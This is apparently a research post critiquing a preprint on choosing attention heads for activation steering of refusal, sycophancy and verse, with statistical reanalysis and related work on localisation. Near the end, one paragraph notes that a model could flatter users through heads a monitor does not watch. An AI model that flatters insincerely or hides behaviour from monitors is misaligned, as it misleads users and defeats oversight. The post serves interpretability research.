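For verse in SOLAR, the heads found by patching work much better than those found by probes when we add the vector, but much worse when we overwrite. Both experiments use the same two sets of heads, so it makes little sense to call one set better for verse without specifying the steering method.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often at least one GCM score was significantly better than a baseline. Three models, three behaviours and two baselines give 18 comparisons for each steering method. GCM won 17 (94%) with addition, 14 (78%) with overwriting and 8 (44%) with ReFT. They conclude that methods without training benefit from well-chosen heads, while ReFT's training makes up for a poor choice. GCM has an advantage in this count because only one of its three scores has to win. The advantage is small, since two of the three usually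 give almost the same result.

### How much the averages and p-values show

An average over 120 settings measures how many settings work, which may not be what a user cares about. Someone who wants verse from Qwen would try several settings and keep the best. On average, activation patching beats random heads on this task (28% against 17% with addition). But when at most 10% of heads were used, the best result was 82% for activation patching and 98% for random heads.

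The average is still useful, because a method that works in many settings needs less tuning. But it includes many settings nobody would choose, and in 10 of the 120 settings $k$ is 100%, so all five methods steer the same heads.

Those 10 settings show how noisy the experiment is, since all five methods should get identical results in them. They mostly do, but for sycophancy in OLMo, success rates for the same intervention differed by up to 10 points. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

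The reported p-values are about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ for activation patching against probes and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ against random heads. They come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method. Each test used 3,240 pairs of success rates, one for each combination of settings, model, behaviour and steering method.

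The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not. If patching finds good heads for refusal in Qwen, it will probably do well at both $\alpha$ = 5 and $\alpha$ = 6, because both settings use the same heads, vectors and prompts. Counting these results as separate pieces of evidence overstates how much evidence there is.

We can get a more cautious estimate by counting each combination of model, behaviour and steering method once, which leaves 27 comparisons of average success:

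| Activation patching against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Chance of this many wins if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 18 | 3 | 6 | About 1% |
| Random heads | 24 | 1 | 2 | About 1 in 190,000 |

Even these 27 comparisons aren't independent, because they share three models and three datasets, so both probabilities are still too small. The advantage over random heads looks real. The advantage over probes probably is too, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the published p-value implies.

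The tests also don't support the claim that knockouts are worse than random selection. The researchers tested only whether knockouts were *better* than random heads and found no good evidence that they were (p = 0.21), which is compatible with the two being equally good.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers ranked the heads on the same 50 baseline prompts that they used to measure success. GCM may therefore favour heads that work unusually well on these prompts. Random selection can't benefit in this way because it ignores the prompts. On new prompts, the researchers steered only with heads chosen by GCM, so we don't know whether those heads would still have beaten the alternatives.

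### Whether the probes were a fair comparison

The preprint presents the comparison between patching and probes as one between causal and correlational evidence, but the two methods also use different token positions. The probes use each head's output at the last token of the combined prompt and response, after the poem is finished. According to the preprint, patching and steering both change the activations of the prompt. A head's output at the end of a poem may clearly indicate that the text is verse even if the head did nothing to make the model write verse.

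The probes also had little data. Each prompt pair gives one baseline example and one target example, for a total of 100 examples per behaviour. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of these and measured accuracy on the remaining 20. A probe's accuracy can therefore take only 21 values, so many of the 1,600 heads must have the same accuracy. Finished poems are easy to tell from finished prose, so many heads probably tied for first place. If so, how the program breaks ties could decide which of them we steer.

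A better test would train the probes at the last token of the prompt and measure their accuracy by cross-validation, using all 100 examples. If patching still did better by 14 points, it would be much clearer that the causal part of the score explains the gap.

An even simpler method is to rank each head by the length of the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. We already compute this vector for steering, so the ranking needs no patching or probes. Attribution patching weights the same kind of difference by a gradient, so comparing the two rankings would show whether we need to know how a head's output affects the model's output, or only how much it changes between prompts.

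### Steering random heads, or all of them

Even if patching finds the best heads, steering may not need them. The next table gives the best success rate across steering strengths when we add the difference of means. The first three columns show results for steering fewer than 10% of the heads, and the last shows results for steering all of them.

| | Best GCM score | Linear probes | Random heads | All heads |
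|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 94% | 58% | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, verse | 96% | 42% | 98% | 100% |
| OLMo, refusal | 96% | 94% | 90% | 98% |
| OLMo, sycophancy | 100% | 96% | 90% | 84% |
| OLMo, verse | 94% | 24% | 18% | 90% |
| SOLAR, refusal | 64% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The comparison gives GCM an advantage because its result is the best of 270 settings, 90 for each of its three scores. Probes and random heads each get the best of 90, and steering all heads gets the best of 10. Steering all heads still matches or beats GCM in five of the seven rows.

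In Qwen, steering all heads worked without scaling the vectors. At $\alpha$ = 1, it succeeded 94% of the time for refusal, 100% for sycophancy and 94% for verse. Steering a random 10% of heads also succeeded 94% of the time for refusal.

SOLAR's refusals are the one exception to the preprint's 80% claim. Steering can make the model refuse, but it takes more heads. Steering all of them at $\alpha$ = 4 gave 90%, and so did steering a random half at $\alpha$ = 6. Steering the half ranked highest by activation patching gave 92% at $\alpha$ = 6, so the ranking hardly mattered with this many heads.

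The strongest evidence for choosing heads carefully comes from verse in OLMo, where steering GCM's heads reached 94% and steering random heads reached only 18%. But steering every head, which requires no ranking, reached 90%.

### What a good ranking saves

The case for GCM looks better if we fix the strength instead of letting each method use its best one. These are the results for Qwen at $\alpha$ = 5, again adding the difference of means:

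| | Activation patching | Knockouts | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 5% of heads | 80% | 30% | 36% | 8% |
| Refusal, 10% of heads | 78% | 86% | 24% | 82% |
| Verse, 5% of heads | 34% | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Verse, 10% of heads | 70% | 80% | 40% | 12% |

Patching is ten times as successful as random selection at producing refusals with 80 heads, but the difference disappears with 160. The ranking therefore lets us steer with fewer heads or less strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call GCM's selection more efficient in this sense.

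Random sets also contain some good heads by chance. A random 10% of Qwen's heads will include, on average, 8 of the 80 that patching ranks highest. The random sets' success therefore doesn't show that the top heads are unimportant. To test that, we would have to exclude the top heads before drawing the random sets.

Some random sets are also much better than others. For verse at $\alpha$ = 10, random heads succeeded 0% of the time at $k$ = 5%, 98% at 6% and 38% at 7%. The researchers probably drew a new set for each percentage, since we would expect smoother results if each larger set contained the smaller one. The 6% set seems to have been lucky. At that percentage, the heads chosen by activation patching succeeded at most 48% of the time at any strength. This suggests that the choice of heads matters a good deal for verse, and that patching scores can miss a far better set.

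Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that verse is harder to steer because it is localised to a minimal set of heads. Their results with addition don't fit this explanation well. If a few heads were responsible, steering the top 1% or 2% of heads ranked by activation patching should have worked, but in Qwen it never succeeded more than 8% of the time. Steering did succeed with larger sets, including all the heads. We would expect this if many heads each contribute a little to verse.

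### Why steering every head can work

Adding vectors to all 1,600 heads doesn't ruin the text because each head gets its own vector, and a head that behaves the same way on both kinds of prompt gets one close to zero. Suppose the outputs of 80 heads differ between the prompts by vectors of length 1, and those of the other 1,520 by vectors of length 0.05. If we measure the total change by the sum of squared lengths, the 80 heads account for 80 out of 83.8, or about 95%.

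Difference-of-means steering therefore already concentrates on certain heads without ranking them. Steering all heads at $\alpha$ = 1 shifts each head by roughly as much as the target prompt would, so we expect this to have much the same effect as the target prompt.

This also puts random selection at a disadvantage that has little to do with where the heads are. Most randomly chosen heads have tiny vectors, so steering at the same $\alpha$ changes them less. We could remove this disadvantage by rescaling the vectors so that every set of heads receives the same total change. If GCM's heads still did better, the size of their vectors would not fully explain their advantage, and they would be better places to steer.

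### Side effects and harder goals

In the preprint's MMLU results, steering the heads chosen by the GCM scores that found the smallest sets for a concept tended to cause the largest losses, while steering all heads at $\alpha$ = 1 caused very little loss. This may be because small sets need high values of $\alpha$ to work. These results are evidence against the argument that steering few heads should do less damage because it leaves the rest of the model alone.

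The successful responses from all-head steering were also fluent and relevant, as the judge required. But the method leaves little room for error in the steering strength, since Qwen's refusals had already collapsed at $\alpha$ = 2. With the top 5% of heads by activation patching, refusal stayed at 70% or more from $\alpha$ = 4 to $\alpha$ = 9. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because $\alpha$ = 2 is double a strength that already worked, and the experiments didn't include strengths such as 0.7 or 1.3. Still, a user who can't tune the strength carefully would be safer with the selected heads.

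Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that choosing heads may not be necessary to control a concept with two values, such as prose and verse. They expect it to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once or making finer distinctions. They think global steering may suit concepts represented broadly across the model, while concepts that are weakly represented or made of interacting variables may need a more precise intervention.

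If we add one vector for verse and another for bluntness to every head, the two changes could interfere. Restricting each vector to a different set of heads might plausibly prevent this. The preprint contains no experiment with two concepts, so this possible advantage of GCM is untested, though worth testing. The heads for the two concepts could also overlap, in which case selecting them would not separate the changes.

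### Editing in the wrong place

In 2023, before GCM, Hase and colleagues questioned whether we need to find the right location to edit factual knowledge, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Researchers had used causal tracing, the form of patching that starts from a noisy prompt, to find where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results gave no insight into which layer would be best to edit, although we would expect the best place to edit a fact to be where it is stored.

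Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their own all-head result as stronger. Someone editing a model who ignores causal tracing still has to pick a layer, whereas steering all heads requires no choice of location.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) took this doubt further. Many studies find a candidate location, change the activations there, and, if behaviour changes as expected, treat that as evidence that the location is responsible. To test how strong this evidence is, Wang and Veitch repeated the original inference-time intervention experiment, which tried to make a language model more truthful.

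The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The test set was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They scored the steered model's answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that it couldn't score well by giving vague answers.

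They first steered in the usual way, by adding a scaled difference of means. The selected heads did much better than 16 sets of 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This result alone is the same kind of evidence as GCM's comparison with random heads.

But Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the head selection and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a probe can't separate true answers from false ones at some head, the difference of means there may be mostly noise. The random heads might have failed because their vectors were bad rather than because the heads were bad places to intervene.

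### The best possible edit at a random head

To separate the place from the vector, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, and trained the edit to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit has the form

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h} W_h b_h$$

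Here $r$ is the layer's usual result and $o$ contains the outputs of all its heads. Training finds a vector $b_h$ to add to the output of head $h$, and the matrix $W_h$ maps $b_h$ into the rest of the model. Training also finds $a$, whose product with $o$ sets the strength of the edit for the current text. To restrict the edit to certain heads, the researchers kept $b_h$ at zero for all other heads.

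Trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked far better than ordinary steering at those heads, and about as well as training the corresponding weights for every head in the model. In the control, trained edits at random heads were often just as effective, even though the same random heads had done very badly with ordinary vectors. The success of trained edits at the selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there.

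Editing 16 heads may be flexible enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained edits for 24 single heads, chosen at random. Five of these edits were as effective as training the whole model, and none of the five heads involved had an accurate probe.

Heads differ, but good ones seem to be common, since 5 of the 24 were each enough and 19 fell short. If the same proportion holds throughout the model, about 213 of its 1,024 heads would each be enough. A random set of 16 would then contain at least one of them about 98% of the time, which could by itself explain why the random sets did so well.

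GCM's experiments with ReFT, which also trains its edits, fit this pattern. For verse in OLMo, the best result was a 100% success rate with only 16 heads, chosen by knockouts. Randomly chosen heads had a higher average success rate on this task than heads chosen by activation patching.

### What a trained edit can and cannot show

A trained edit can add something to a head's output that the head would never produce itself. Suppose a head normally tracks punctuation, but later layers happen to respond to a certain direction in its output in a way that makes the model's answers more careful. Training can find that direction, and the edit then works even though the head has nothing to do with truthfulness in ordinary use.

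Wang and Veitch's edit is also not fully local. By their description, it changes only the chosen heads, but $a$, which sets its strength, can use the outputs of every head in the layer. A successful edit at one head might therefore depend on information from the layer's other heads. This doesn't restore the case that the 16 selected heads are special, since the edits at those heads could also use information from other heads.

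Activation patching is more constrained because it can only insert an output that the head produces on the target prompt. It can't create a new use for a head that ignores the difference between prose and verse. The argument against edits as evidence therefore applies more to GCM's steering results than to its patching scores. It applies fully to the inference that verse is located in certain heads because steering them works.

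The heads with accurate probes had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, but none when the model wrote its own answers. A change can make a fixed true answer more probable than a fixed false one while both remain very unlikely. GCM's score also compares fixed texts, so it could be misleading in the same way.

Wang and Veitch tested only one model and one behaviour, chose their heads with probes instead of causal scores, and trained on 6,560 pairs of answers. GCM has only 50 pairs for each behaviour, and most of its experiments involve no training. Wang and Veitch's results give us reason to expect that other heads could also produce verse, but we can't tell from them how easily we would find the right vectors for those heads.

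### Three meanings of "the right heads"

Wang and Veitch point out that people use "localisation" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that editing a particular place in the model can change the behaviour. The strongest is that editing any other place wouldn't change it, or at least that the model needs this place to produce the behaviour. For GCM, we can distinguish three claims.

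The first claim is that the selected heads carry the difference between the two prompts. The patching scores are direct evidence for this, since inserting a head's target output moves the model towards the target response. The claim can be true even if steering elsewhere works equally well. Steering experiments add little support, because steering with heads that don't normally carry the difference may also work.

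One could instead claim that the selected heads are efficient places to steer, meaning that steering them takes fewer heads or less strength. GCM has reasonable evidence that they are more efficient than random heads, at least when steering adds the difference of means. The evidence that they are more efficient than heads chosen by probes is weaker, and there is none yet that they are more efficient than heads chosen by simply ranking vector lengths. Efficiency also depends on the steering method, as the results for verse in SOLAR show.

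Steering the behaviours in the preprint does not require the heads picked by causal scores. Steering all heads together works in most cases, steering random heads often works, and the choice of heads matters even less when the edits are trained.

Efficiency is enough for steering, but monitoring a model requires something closer to the strongest claim. Suppose we watch the 16 heads that rank highest for sycophancy and see nothing unusual. The model could still be flattering the user through other heads, so we couldn't conclude that its praise was sincere. Wang and Veitch similarly argue that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require showing that those heads are unique or at least necessary.

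### How many heads other models need

GCM's results come from three models of similar size, so its best percentages may not apply elsewhere. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well related methods generalise, including function vectors. To steer with a function vector, the experimenter ranks the heads, adds together the top heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task, and inserts the sum at a single layer. If this works, the model can do the task without seeing any examples.

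The experiment covered 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks had short answers, such as giving the capital of a country, finding an antonym or translating a word. For each model and task, the result was compared with the model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples.

| Method | Reached half of the five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
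| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of combinations | 20% of combinations |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Task vectors copy the activation of a whole layer and involve no choice of heads. They beat function vectors with default settings but lost to function vectors with tuned settings. The tuned version had a large advantage because the researchers could search over the number of heads and the strength as well as the layer. The table therefore doesn't show that the tuned version won because it selected heads.

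The best number of heads varied with the task. Grammar, factual questions and translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, while translation from English into other languages improved with 64 or 128. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against localisation for that model and task.

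They also found that models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, did better than their base versions when the vector included more heads. They suggest that this training may spread access to information more widely through the model. If they are right, this could help explain why steering many heads works so well in GCM's models, which have all had such training. A base model might then depend more on a few heads.

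Function vectors move the heads' outputs to one layer, whereas GCM changes each head in place, and the answers in the function vector experiments are very short. So these results don't show how many heads are needed to steer a model into verse. They do show that models of similar size can behave very differently. Da Silva and colleagues compared the numbers of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and other architectural features, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer. A percentage of heads that works in Qwen is therefore only a starting point for another model.

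### A more decisive comparison

We could settle much of the question about efficiency with a smaller experiment than the original. We would fix the share of heads at 5% and compare GCM with probes at the end of the prompt, ranking by vector length, and 100 random sets instead of one. We would apply the same total change to every set, choose the steering strength on one group of prompts, and measure success on another.

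For one model and one behaviour, testing 100 random sets at ten strengths with 50 prompts takes 50,000 responses. The original comparison used 810,000. The random sets would give us a distribution, so we could say, for example, that GCM's heads beat 97 of the 100 sets, which would be much easier to interpret than a p-value from 3,240 overlapping comparisons.

Half of the random sets should exclude the heads that GCM ranks in its top 10%. If those sets steered as well as the others, GCM's best heads would not be the reason that random steering works. If they steered much worse, a few high-ranking heads would be producing most of the steering effect in the random sets too.
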